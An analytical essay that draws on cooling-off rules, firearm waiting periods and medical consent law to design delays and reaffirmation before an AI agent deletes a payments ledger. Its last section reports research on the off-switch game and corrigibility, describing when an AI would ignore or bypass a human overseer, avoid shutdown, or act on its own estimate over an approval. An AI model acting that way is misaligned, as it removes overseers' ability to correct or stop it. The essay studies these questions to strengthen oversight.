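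In one experiment the economists describe, office workers chose a snack that they would receive late in the afternoon a week later, when they could expect to be hungry. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 42% of those who chose straight after lunch.

A simple version of the theory treats a person's prediction as a mixture of the present feeling and the true future one:

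predicted value = α × value felt now + (1 − α) × true later value

Here α measures the bias, from 0 for someone who predicts perfectly to 1 for someone who expects no change at all. Suppose α is 0.5 and a vacuum cleaner costs $280. It feels worth $400 to the buyer during the demonstration, but will be worth $200 once the excitement has gone. The buyer predicts a value of $300 and signs. Three days later half the excitement has worn off, so the vacuum cleaner feels worth $300 and the buyer predicts a value of $250. That is still $50 too high, but it is below the price, so the buyer makes the right choice and cancels.

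In the economists' model, a dealer who knows about this bias uses more sales hype and charges a higher price. A cooling-off period reduces both, because buyers make their final decision after some of their excitement has faded. The drawback is that people who really want the product have to wait for it. Delay is therefore most worthwhile when feelings fade quickly and waiting does little harm. Delays hurt the payments company, so any it imposes have to be short.

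In the model, buyers receive the product only after the cooling-off period ends, and they cancel as soon as the purchase no longer looks worthwhile. Many real rules allow earlier delivery, and real buyers often fail to cancel.

### When the deal takes effect

The FTC's rule gives US consumers three days to cancel many purchases made at home or at certain other places away from the seller's usual premises. The contract takes effect when the buyer signs and stands unless the buyer cancels.

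A second three-day rule covers many loans secured on the borrower's home, though not the mortgage used to buy it. Sovern records that the House of Representatives voted in 1968 to make lenders disclose their terms three days before the deal, but negotiators from the two chambers of Congress replaced this with a right to cancel until midnight on the third business day after it. Their report gave no reason for the change. Lenders generally have to withhold the money until this period ends, but a borrower who does nothing has still agreed to the loan.

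The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives buyers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made online, by telephone or away from the seller's premises. The contract binds both sides from the start and stands unless the buyer withdraws. For goods, the 14 days normally run from delivery, so buyers can examine what they bought before deciding.

### How often people cancel

Sovern's research assistants phoned 1,875 US businesses in 2010, most of them home-improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of these, 155 said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of those businesses, 35% said customers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported that 10% or more of their customers cancelled.

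Customers seem more likely to cancel when sellers tell them aloud that they can. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right in conversation. The sellers chose whether to mention it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. One seller admitted not mentioning it because that might prompt a cancellation. The survey also has weaknesses, since only about one business in nine took part and the cancellation rates are the sellers' own estimates.

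Older research supports the same conclusion. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, none of the more than 1,400 consumers questioned reported using the three-day rule. Most buyers had no reason to, because only 28 were less than very satisfied with their purchase. But 82% of buyers received the goods only after the three days were over, so they had to decide whether to cancel before they could see what they had bought.

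Consumer Affairs Victoria found more use of cooling-off periods. Based on telephone interviews with 1,500 people, it estimated that about 8% of the state's consumers had cancelled a contract during one in the previous two years. This is consistent with Sovern's results, because a person may sign many contracts in two years and cancel only one. The Victorian study also found that people rarely cancelled contracts for building work or retirement villages. Those who had doubts usually dropped out during the long negotiations before signing, which evidently gave them useful time to think.

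Cancellations might also be rare because the rules work. A salesperson gains less by bullying a customer who can cancel later, so perhaps sellers behave better and buyers have less to regret. Consumer Affairs Victoria raises this possibility, and several officials told the FTC that complaints had fallen sharply after their states adopted cooling-off laws.

Sovern doubts that cooling-off rules deter sellers, because sellers have little to fear if almost nobody cancels. Michigan already had such a law when its consumer council received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales, and the customer had tried to cancel within three days in only seven of those cases. Cancellation rates alone can't settle the question, since they would be low whether sellers had reformed or buyers had failed to act. In any case, the payments company can't count on deterrence, because unlike a seller, who loses the commission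 when a sale is cancelled, an agent that has already deleted the ledger loses nothing when the manager has second thoughts.

### Making people confirm

Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes an experiment run with Josh Newton, also at Deakin University in Australia. They compared cooling-off and opt-in arrangements in an online survey of 759 people. People who had a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they thought the alternative was better. Around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

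Harrison concludes that a contract signed at home should take effect only if the buyer contacts the company 24 to 48 hours later to confirm it. The seller should not be able to contact the buyer in the meantime, because that would let the pressure start again. According to Sovern, a model law that the US National Consumer Law Center drafted in 1970, before the experiment, would have required written confirmation of sales made away from the seller's premises.

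Harrison's article gives few figures, and people may behave differently in a survey than with their own money. But other research supports part of the explanation, which is that people value things more once they own them. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which people looked at a coffee mug and predicted how much they would sell it for if they owned it. One group predicted $3.73 on average, but asked for $5.40 after receiving the mug. A buyer may therefore take something home intending to return it if it disappoints, then find it harder to give up than expected.

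Harrison adds that people find it hard to admit a mistake, especially after putting effort into a decision. A manager may feel the same reluctance after spending an hour preparing to approve a rebuild, when their name is already in the log.

### Waiting periods for firearms

Gun waiting periods put the delay before the irreversible step. In US states that have them, the buyer typically has to wait two to seven days between purchase and delivery. The buyer doesn't have to cancel anything to get this delay, and a violent or suicidal impulse may pass before they have the gun.

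The best-known estimate comes from *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017), which compared changes in death rates in states that adopted waiting periods with changes in other states between 1970 and 2014. It found that the waits reduced gun homicides by about 17%. It found a 17% reduction again when it looked only at 1990 to 1998, a period in which a federal law, the Brady Act, imposed a five-day wait on 19 states. Those states had not chosen the wait themselves, so a local change is less likely to have caused both the new rule and the fall in killings. However, the Brady Act also introduced background checks, and the researchers had to separate the two effects statistically.

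Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11% in the longer analysis, but this result did not hold up when Luca and colleagues allowed each state its own long-term trend. They also found some evidence that a few people had switched to other methods of suicide.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) found much smaller effects. It estimated that waiting periods lowered gun homicides by 1%, with a 95% interval from a 13% fall to a 14% rise. For gun suicides, the estimate was a 2% fall, with an interval from a 9% fall to a 6% rise. Part of the disagreement comes from the method. After surveying experts, Schell and colleagues began by assuming that a single law was unlikely to change gun deaths by more than about 20%, which pulls large estimates toward zero. They also measured changes only over the first five years after each law. Even so,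 their results make it unsafe to rely on the 17% figure for homicides.

Newer studies of suicide mostly find a benefit but disagree about its size. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026), a working paper that uses county records from 1959 to 2019, reports that gun suicides fell by 12% after states adopted waiting periods. An earlier draft (Compta and Hadah, 2025) found an overall reduction about half as large, which could have been due to chance. The 2026 paper also reports that gun suicides rose by 4.5% after states repealed their waiting periods. But suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%, which repealing a gun law is unlikely to explain, so other factors were probably raising suicides in those states.

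Wisconsin repealed its 48-hour wait for handguns in June 2015. Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, estimates that handgun suicides then rose by about 30%. Wisconsin's rate had already been climbing faster than in the eight states that kept their waiting periods, so a simple comparison would have attributed the earlier trend to the repeal. Powell developed a statistical method to account for this. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and comes from a single state.

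A 2023 review by the research organization RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and limited evidence about suicides overall, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025). That still seems a fair judgment. A waiting period does nothing to stop someone who already owns a gun, so a modest fall in all gun suicides could hide a large effect on the people it delays.

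The effect of a waiting period also depends on where people live. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a summary from a social science data archive, describes a 2025 study by Grace Arnold and Michael Priestley, which found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5%. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, since people closer to the border could more easily avoid the wait. For the same reason, a hold on deleting the ledger has to cover every way the agent could delete it.

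### Choosing between cancellation and reaffirmation

The arrangements differ in when they take effect and in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | When it takes effect | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US three-day rule for sales at home | When the buyer signs | The sale stands |
| EU 14-day right of withdrawal | When the parties agree | The sale stands |
| Harrison's opt-in | When the buyer confirms, 24 to 48 hours after signing | The contract lapses |
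| Firearm waiting period | When the buyer receives the gun, after the wait | The gun stays with the dealer |

A right to cancel is useless once the agent has deleted the ledger, so the delay has to come before the deletion. The company must then decide what happens if the manager hasn't responded by the end of the delay. The agent could go ahead unless the manager objects, or the approval could lapse unless the manager gives a second one, called a reaffirmation.

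Some managers will do nothing under either arrangement, because they have forgotten, fallen asleep or moved on to another problem. If silence means yes, their neglect lets bad rebuilds through. If it means no, their neglect holds up good ones. Assuming that managers neglect good and bad requests equally often, reaffirmation is better when:

chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > chance the action is right × cost of a lapse

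If earlier checks have already caught 60% of bad rebuilds, about 2% of the rebuilds that managers approve are still mistakes, and the expected loss is about $200,000 per approval. An approval that nobody confirms should therefore lapse unless the lapse would cost more than about $204,000, or 20 hours of frozen payments. Somebody would normally notice the lapse long before 20 hours had passed.

By the same figures, an hour's wait costs $10,000, so it saves more than it costs if the second look catches more than 5% of the remaining mistakes. Harrison's minimum of 24 hours would cost $240,000, which is more than the company could save even if the second look caught every remaining mistake.

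The person taking a second look also needs new information. Most buyers in the 1981 survey had to decide whether to cancel before their goods arrived, and a manager who rereads the same prompt an hour later is in much the same position.

The company can let the agent take easily reversed actions, such as restarting a server, and keep the right to cancel them. But an action is not safe merely because somebody could undo it. If a bank allows a day to recall a mistaken transfer, the company still needs someone to look for the mistake during that day. Otherwise it may not use its right to recall the money, just as most consumers don't use their right to cancel.

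In the ledger case, suppose the export of the 4,112 missing payments finishes at 09:00 and the manager approves the deletion. The software holds the command until 10:00. During that hour, an engineer loads the exported payments into the test copy and checks that customers' balances are correct. The agent may answer factual questions, but the software blocks any further argument for the deletion.

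At 10:00 the software sends the manager a neutral reminder with the engineer's result. Harrison found that many people respond only when contacted, which is a good reason to send a reminder, but it should not come from the agent. An assessor also tells the manager aloud that refusing is still possible, since Sovern's survey suggests that people may overlook a right they have only seen in writing. To reaffirm the approval, the manager must write out the decision again, naming the deletion and the result of the check. If no answer arrives by 10:30, the approval lapses and payments stay frozen until somebody makes a new request.

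## What waiting periods in medical law have achieved

The rules for some irreversible medical procedures are similar to holding the deletion until 10:00 and then asking the manager again. Patients must wait, and in some cases must consent again just before the procedure begins. Waiting can harm a patient far more than a shopper, because the patient may be in pain or may lose the ability to consent before the wait ends.

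### Cosmetic surgery in Australia

The Medical Board of Australia's *Guidelines for registered medical practitioners who perform cosmetic surgery and procedures* (2023) set out the steps required before anyone can have cosmetic surgery in Australia. They mostly state the rules without giving reasons, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Referral from a doctor who is independent of the surgeon and performs no cosmetic procedures | Advice from someone who profits from the operation |
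| At least two consultations, one of them in person with the surgeon | Deciding in a single visit |
| No request to sign a consent form at the first consultation | Signing under the influence of a sales pitch |
| Signed consent, given at a consultation with the surgeon | Signing without a chance to question the person who will operate |
| At least seven days before the patient can book or pay a deposit | Going ahead because of money already spent |
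| Confirmation of consent on the day of surgery | Relying on a decision the patient has since dropped |

The surgeon must also ask why the patient wants the operation, including whether they feel a need to please others, and must discuss the option of not having it. Patients under 18 wait three months, and the guidelines say they should be encouraged to talk to their own doctor during that time.

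An earlier version of the Medical Board of Australia's *Guidelines for registered medical practitioners who perform cosmetic medical and surgical procedures* placed the seven-day wait between consent and the procedure, so a patient who had surgery on the eighth day must have spent some of the wait with a date already fixed. Under the 2023 rules, the seven days must pass before the procedure is booked.

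A company can commit itself too early in a similar way. If it tells customers at 09:00 that payments will resume at 11:00, the manager who has to reaffirm the deletion at 10:00 will find it harder to refuse. The company should wait until after the second approval to announce a time.

### Assisted dying in Canada

Canada has tested waiting periods in medicine on a much larger scale. Since 2016, doctors and nurse practitioners there have been allowed to end the life of an adult who requests it and meets the legal conditions. *How Quebec has influenced medical assistance in dying across Canada* (Desautels, 2026) gives the latest count of these deaths as 16,499, or 5.1% of all deaths in the country.

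The 2016 law required 10 clear days between the signed request and the procedure. Immediately before the procedure, the clinician also had to offer the patient a chance to withdraw and obtain their express consent, known as final consent. A patient who lost capacity during the wait could no longer have the procedure, even if they had asked for it consistently.

Parliament changed these rules in 2021. The table follows the comparison in *Practitioners’ experiences with 2021 amendments to Canada’s medical assistance in dying law* (Close, Downie and White, 2023).

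| | 2016 rules | Since 2021, if natural death is reasonably foreseeable | Since 2021, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait | 10 days from the signed request | None | 90 days from the start of the first assessment |
| Grounds for shortening it | Death or loss of capacity is imminent | Not applicable | Loss of capacity is imminent and both assessments are complete |
| Final consent | Required | Patient can waive it in advance | Required |

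Since 2021, a narrow exception to final consent has also covered patients who take the drugs themselves. They can agree beforehand that a clinician will end their life if the drugs leave them alive but unable to consent.

The 90 days are for investigation as well as reflection. If neither assessor has expertise in the patient's condition, they must consult someone who does. They must also discuss with the patient the available ways of relieving the suffering. Ninety days may be too short for this. In *Navigating medical assistance in dying from Bill C-14 to Bill C-7* (Pesut, Thorne and colleagues, 2021), one participant said that some specialists in her area had waiting lists longer than 90 days.

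### Fear of losing capacity

Pesut and colleagues interviewed 50 nurses and nurse practitioners, who found the 10-day wait and final consent the hardest safeguards in assisted dying to work with. Their biggest concern was that patients were choosing to die earlier than they wanted because they feared losing the capacity to consent. Families asked whether to withhold pain medication from a relative who was becoming too drowsy to respond. One woman had a stroke half an hour before the procedure, and her family begged her to wake up and say yes.

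In *Health care providers’ ethical perspectives on waiver of final consent* (Variath, Peter and colleagues, 2022), clinicians reported that patients also often went without relief, refusing or underusing medication that might cloud their minds. Audrey Parker, who spoke publicly about her fear of losing capacity, requested an assisted death early. The campaign that led to the waiver of final consent was named after her.

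The law allowed for urgent cases, but clinicians found it hard to predict who was about to lose capacity. The 10-day wait was shortened for 34.3% of people who had an assisted death in 2020 (Variath, Peter and colleagues, 2022, *Experiences of healthcare providers with eligible patients' loss of decision-making capacity*). Some nurses interviewed by Pesut and colleagues had seen clinicians go further and give the final injection when the patient's ability to consent had become questionable. The nurses mostly thought this was ethical, but a safeguard offers little protection against careless clinicians if conscientious ones feel obliged to break it.

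Close and colleagues interviewed 32 clinicians, and nearly all were glad that the 10-day wait had ended for dying patients. Many patients had thought about an assisted death long before they signed anything, so the wait only prolonged their suffering. One clinician described patients' anger at having to wait after finally finding out how to apply.

Another clinician in that study missed the wait because it made people pause, gave families time together and put less pressure on providers. Clinicians also told Variath and colleagues that patients had occasionally changed their minds, and that others never set a date because knowing they had the option was comfort enough. *Legislation on Medical Assistance in Dying (MAID)*, an article on Italian law, suggests that a week for reflection could help when death is not imminent, with medical information and perhaps the family's involvement. It also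 says that the delay has to be weighed against further suffering.

These interviews cannot show how many people the 10 days protected. The participants were clinicians, most of whom worked in assisted dying, and they reported patients' views secondhand. Variath and colleagues also recruited only people who had seen an eligible patient lose capacity, so that harm is prominent in their interviews.

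### Waiving final consent

Under the waiver, a dying patient who is already eligible makes a written arrangement with a particular clinician for a particular day. The clinician must have told the patient about the risk of losing capacity before then. If the patient does lose capacity, the clinician may go ahead on or before that day, unless the patient refuses or resists by words, sounds or gestures.

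Most clinicians interviewed by Variath and colleagues supported the idea but expected practical problems. A patient's wishes might change before a distant date, so some wanted to review the arrangement regularly. They also worried about recognizing resistance, because a confused patient may push away any needle. Others doubted that they could end the life of someone who had lost capacity but now seemed content.

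Advance requests cause less controversy in Belgium and Luxembourg, where clinicians may act on them only if the patient is irreversibly unconscious. Irreversible unconsciousness is easier to verify than intolerable suffering in a person with dementia.

Canada's federal government may soon let some people with incurable illnesses authorize an assisted death before they lose capacity. EconoTimes' *Canada Plans Advance MAID Consent as Federal Details Remain Pending* (2026) reported the plan in October 2026. Quebec has had its own system for advance requests since October 2024. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026), issued in November, assesses a new bill on assisted dying against constitutional rights.

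### Whether waiting changes the decision

Research on abortion offers better evidence about changes of mind, because researchers can ask people what they want before the wait and contact them afterward. In 2012, Utah began requiring women to wait 72 hours between an information visit and an abortion. Roberts, Turok and Belusa enrolled 500 women at that visit and reached 309 of them by telephone three weeks later (*Utah's 72‐Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, 2016). By then, 86% of those reached had had an abortion and 8% no longer wanted one.

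Most of the women who did not go ahead had been unsure at the start. Before receiving the state's information, they had said which outcome they preferred and answered questions about how settled they felt.

| At the information visit | Share of women | Did not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred abortion, not conflicted | 70% | 7 women, about 3% of this group |
| Preferred abortion, but conflicted | 25% | 9 women, about 12% |
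| Preferred to have the baby | 5% | 11 women, about 70% |

The percentages in the last column rest on the assumption that the women reached by telephone had the same mix of preferences as everyone who completed the first survey. The counts include one woman who was still deciding and one who missed her clinic's time limit because of the wait.

The study does not show that the wait changed anyone's mind, because it had no comparison group and lost contact with more than a third of participants. Roberts and colleagues' figure of 8% was similar to the figure in one of the two studies they compare it with and higher than in the other, though both studies came from places with little or no wait.

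Jessica Sanders and colleagues compared clinic records from before and after Utah lengthened its waiting period from 24 to 72 hours. The share of women who returned for an abortion fell from 80% to 77%, according to the Milken Institute School of Public Health's *New in Women's Health Issues* (2016). Changes of mind may explain some of that small difference, but the study did not examine why women stayed away. Some may have been unable to afford a second trip or may have gone to another state. Of the women surveyed who did return, 62% said the wait had affected them badly, most often through lost wages.

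The actual wait was also much longer than the law required. In the study by Roberts and colleagues, it averaged eight days, mainly because women had to schedule around the clinic's available appointments. *Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access* (Ehrenreich and Marston, 2019) found waits of 5 to 17 days among women who had their information visit by video.

De Londras, Cleeve and colleagues (2022) reviewed 34 US studies in *The impact of mandatory waiting periods on abortion-related outcomes*. They concluded that mandatory waits before an abortion cause delay and expense and leave most women as certain of their decision as before. They prepared the review for the World Health Organization, which recommends against mandatory waits. That recommendation rests on human rights law as well as the data, because the review weighed both.

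The law's sponsor, Steve Eliason, replied that nobody had expected every woman to change her mind. In KQED's *Study mandatory waiting period stopped few abortions*, he asked, "Even if it's effective for a handful of people, what's the rush?" His argument is reasonable when a wait is a small burden, but Utah's wait was a larger one. An optional wait might also help the same people. In *Abortion policy implementation in Ireland*, all but one of the family doctors interviewed wanted Ireland's three-day wait removed or made optional, though several thought it useful for some patients.

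### Twenty minutes of information

US patients whose sterilization is paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, must sign a consent form at least 30 days and at most 180 days before the operation. The government introduced the rule in the 1970s, after doctors had coerced poor and minority women into sterilization. The rule now prevents some women who want the operation from getting it. *A Decision Aid to Support Tubal Sterilization Decision-Making Among Pregnant Women* (Borrero, Mosley and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found nearly half of requests went unfulfilled, though the wait is only one of several barriers.

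To test whether better information would help, Borrero and colleagues randomly gave half of 350 pregnant women considering sterilization a web-based guide. It explained the operation, compared it with other contraceptives and helped the women think about what they wanted, taking less than 20 minutes on average. Immediately afterward, the women who had used the guide answered 76.5% of factual questions correctly, compared with 55.6% for the other women, a difference of 20.8 percentage points after allowing for differences between the clinics. About 90% of those who had used the guide knew that a doctor could not easily reverse the operation, compared with 39% of those who had not.

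In the group without the guide, time and ordinary care raised the score by only about six points, to 61.4%, after about four months. Most of the women had received counseling by then. The guide's advantage had shrunk to 6.7 points, partly because its users had forgotten some of what they learned.

The trial did not compare the guide with the 30-day wait directly, and it measured knowledge and certainty, not later regret. A wait can also protect someone from pressure, which a guide may not do. Borrero and colleagues therefore want a proven way to inform patients in place before anyone shortens the wait. But if the problem is that the person does not know what is irreversible, explaining it works better than waiting.

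### Setting the wait for an AI action

A company should make the wait long enough to finish the check and read the result. For the ledger, that is the hour the engineer needs for the final check on the test copy. The manager should see the main facts again at 10:00, because people forget. The approval should expire if the deletion has not started within a few hours.

The Utah study also suggests asking people how sure they are before the wait begins. A manager who names a doubt at 09:00 gives the engineer something specific to investigate. But the company should keep the hold even when the manager feels certain, because that certainty is poor evidence that a backup is complete. The Utah study differs in this respect, since a woman's certainty about her own pregnancy is good evidence of what she wants.

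Someone must also be available when the hold ends. If a one-hour hold ran over in the same proportion as Utah's three-day waiting period, it would last about 2 hours 40 minutes and cost $27,000 in frozen payments instead of $10,000.

The manager's approval at 10:00 serves the same purpose as final consent, and it could create the same fear. A manager who is close to the 16-hour limit and believes that nobody else will handle the request properly has a reason to approve too early or hide how tired they are, much as patients died sooner or refused pain relief. Canada could not avoid this problem by asking somebody else, because only the patient can consent to their own death. The company can avoid it, and should require a live approval at the moment of deletion but accept it from any fit person who has the authority and has read the engineer's result.

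In an emergency, the company may have to shorten the wait, but it should keep the essential checks, as Canada's 90-day rule does. Two people should certify the emergency separately, and neither should be the person pressing for the deletion. One should be an engineer who has confirmed the threatened damage from records the agent did not write. The two certifiers must establish that the deadline is real and that no temporary measure would prevent the harm.

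Whether to lift the hold also depends on the size of the threatened loss. If a second look would halve the remaining expected loss of $200,000, holding for an hour saves $100,000 and costs $10,000. Lifting the hold makes sense only if waiting would cause more than $90,000 of damage that the freeze cannot prevent. The company should also track how often it lifts holds. If it lifts a third of them, as Canadian clinicians did with waiting periods in 2020, either the standard wait is too long or staff are too quick to declare emergencies.

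### An advance authorization for the ledger

An advance authorization is permission that someone gives while fit for an action to be taken later under stated conditions. Suppose the rested manager approves the deletion at 09:00 but has a hospital appointment and cannot be reached between 09:45 and 14:00. The manager could write this before leaving:

> I am the duty manager, I slept for seven hours last night, and I am writing this at 09:10 on Tuesday. The agent may delete the live ledger and rebuild it from Monday's 23:00 backup, once, starting between 10:00 and 12:00 today. Before it starts, the engineer must confirm in writing that the test copy contains all 4,112 exported payments and shows the correct balance for every customer. Payments stay frozen until the rebuild finishes. This permission ends and the decision passes to the fallback approver if any of these facts proves wrong, if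 nobody can confirm one of them, or if anyone on the on-call list objects. If the rebuild stops partway, the agent must call the engineer and do nothing further.

Like the Canadian waiver, the paragraph specifies the action and the day, and an objection cancels it. Clinicians have to judge whether a movement counts as resistance, but the company can treat any objection as enough to cancel, because a mistaken one only prolongs the freeze. The paragraph also depends on facts that someone can check, as the Belgian rule does.

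The next table tests it against events the manager did not foresee.

| After 09:10 | Effect on the permission | Right result? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer finds a payment that the export missed | It ends | Yes |
| A colleague on call distrusts the backup but cannot say why | It ends | Yes, at the price of some delay |
| The engineer who confirms the balances has been awake for 20 hours | It stands | No |
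| A court orders the company to preserve the live ledger as evidence | It stands | No |
| New storage arrives early, so the company could build the new ledger beside the old one | It stands | No |

The manager could fix the third case by requiring a rested engineer. The last two are harder to fix because every stated condition still holds, but the reason for deletion is gone. Under the reasoning in *Re T*, the permission should not extend to circumstances the manager never considered, but the agent may not recognize them. Adding "unless something happens that I would want to know about" helps only if a person is there to apply it.

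For an irreversible deletion, a fit colleague with authority should therefore read the paragraph at 10:00, ask what has changed since 09:10, and then decide. The paragraph still saves the colleague time because it shows what the manager checked and what would have changed the manager's mind.

If no such colleague is available, the company can compare the risks. Keeping payments frozen from 10:00 until the manager returns at 14:00 costs $40,000. Acting on the paragraph alone is better only if it has less than a 0.4% chance of allowing a $10 million mistake that the manager would have caught after returning. Few companies could be that confident when the possibilities include a court order or an early delivery of storage.

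An advance authorization is safe on its own when the action is easy to reverse. At 18:00, after about ten hours awake, the on-call manager could have authorized the agent to freeze payments if it reported a corrupted ledger and got no answer within five minutes. The freeze would have started that night even if the manager had fallen asleep, and anyone on call could have lifted it.

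## Deciding who judges the overseer and who takes over

The rested manager's written permission is safe only if a fit colleague reads it before the deletion, and somebody has to judge whether that colleague is fit. The judge could be the overseer, another colleague, the employer, an automatic monitor or the AI agent itself. Each would have different evidence and could get the answer wrong for different reasons.

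| Judge | What it has to go on | Interest in the answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer | Their own sleep, drinking, illness and fears | May want to finish the job, or to avoid it | Feeling fine after many short nights |
| A colleague | The overseer's speech and answers | May want to spare a friend, or avoid taking over | Missing sleep loss |
| The employer | Schedules, training and past incidents | Pays for every delay | Clearing whoever is likely to approve |
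| An automatic monitor | Approval times, login times and planted tests | None, but the employer chooses its settings | Treating a slow reader as a distracted one |
| The AI agent | Every reply to its own requests | Cannot finish its task without an approval | Treating agreement as a sign of competence |

None of the judges has all the evidence, so the company should let any of them raise a doubt but allow only a trained colleague to clear the overseer. This produces more false alarms. If four judges each wrongly doubt 5% of fit overseers, independently of one another, together they will wrongly doubt about 19%. The company can afford this if each doubt leads to a ten-minute conversation, which costs about $1,700 in frozen payments, or an average of $310 per request. If every doubt froze payments until 06:00, the average would be about $6,200.

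The employer should write the rules in advance and take no part in the verdict on the night. The colleague should not report to whoever wants the deletion.

### The off-switch game

The AI agent is the most contentious judge, because the overseer is supposed to be checking it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked why an AI that could escape human control would leave a person in charge. In their game, a robot wants the best outcome for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

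If the human always judges correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, because the human allows good actions and stops bad ones. Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that its action is good. A good action is worth 10 to the human, a bad one costs 20, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the human answers correctly with probability *r*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

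0.8 × r × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − r) × 20 = 12r − 4

| Human's chance of answering correctly | Value of waiting | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 67% | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | −2 |

If the human is right less than two-thirds of the time, the robot does better by ignoring them. This threshold rises as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. At 95% confidence, it would wait only for someone who is right more than about 90% of the time, and at 99%, only for someone who is right more than 98% of the time.

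Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who errs more often when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that:

gain from waiting = σ² × human's responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, averaged over the robot's belief about that value. The robot is overruled when the human rejects its best guess. The robot therefore has the most reason to wait when it is very unsure of the action's value and the human's answer depends heavily on whether the action is good.

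Their example of the opposite is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler pressing an off switch would reveal almost nothing about whether the car was driving badly. A manager who has been awake for 19 hours is far more capable than a toddler, but an agent that defers only because people are reliable has least reason to defer when its overseer is exhausted. An overseer who approves everything also gives the agent no reason to wait, because waiting leads to the same result as acting at once.

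The model leaves out some complications. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch and consult that source before deciding. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave the human and the AI different information. They found that an AI playing optimally sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, and that letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less.

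### Whether an AI should always obey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that a robot that always obeys can never do better than its orders. A robot that instead uses those orders to estimate what the human wants, and acts on that estimate, does at least as well on average, and better if the human makes mistakes. Its advantage is eventually largest with the most error-prone humans, although it learns from them more slowly. They suggest that a car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

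The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the human. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out things the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than fully obedient robots. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant things erred toward obedience but still did better than fully obedient ones. Milli and colleagues also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have chosen the same action based on its model. If its choices often differ from the orders, the model is probably wrong and the robot should keep obeying.

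Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an AI with a faulty model has no reason to obey a shutdown order. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, an AI learns what a person values from what that person does. Carey's example has a 10% chance of a programming error that makes the AI value a disaster as a benefit. The action the AI then favors is disastrous half the time, causing a loss of 50. So in 5% of cases the AI goes ahead with a disastrous action despite the order to shut down, for an average loss of 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so they lose on average whatever orders they give.

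If the same AI obeys shutdown orders by a fixed rule, the human has a strategy that gains 0.9 on average. The rule fails if the AI can avoid the point at which the human could shut it down. Carey wants safety to depend on one small, verified component, because an off switch is meant for when everything else has failed.

The ledger case shows how much a faulty estimate can matter. Suppose a good rebuild is worth $100,000 to the company. With a 5% chance of a $10 million mistake, acting at once loses $405,000 on average, so an agent that stopped relying on the manager would leave the ledger alone. But if the agent wrongly put the chance of a mistake at 0.1%, it would expect to gain about $90,000 by acting at once. It would then bypass any manager it considered less than 91% reliable.

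An agent can also misjudge the manager. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI of this kind obeys shutdown requests if several conditions hold, one of which is that it knows what the human has observed. An agent that does not know about the manager's call to the bank could mistake a well-founded refusal for confusion. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result depends on the AI already trying to serve the human, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds in deference through separate objectives, so that it does not depend on the AI's opinion of the human, and proves that these objectives work in a version of Garber and colleagues' game.

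*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as being about whether ignoring a bad shutdown order is desirable or a flaw. In practice the two sides are closer than that suggests, because Milli and colleagues also want robots to err on the side of obedience until their models improve.

### What an agent should do with a doubtful approval

Both papers are mainly about an AI that ignores a human's order, whereas the danger at 02:40 is that the agent will act on an approval from a manager who was too tired to make the decision.

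One view is that the agent should obey any genuine approval and leave the company to check whether managers are fit. The company can then predict what the agent will do, and the agent cannot use doubts about people to get its own way. But the company's check may fail, and the agent may be the only one to notice that a manager approved a deletion in two seconds.

Others would let the agent act on its own estimate of what the company needs. This could be the best policy in the long run, for the reason Milli and colleagues give, and it could already help when an intruder is emptying accounts and the only person on call is incoherent. But it removes the check when the agent is most confident, including when the agent is wrong. Even if its estimate were correct, the agent would not have the company's permission to destroy the ledger.

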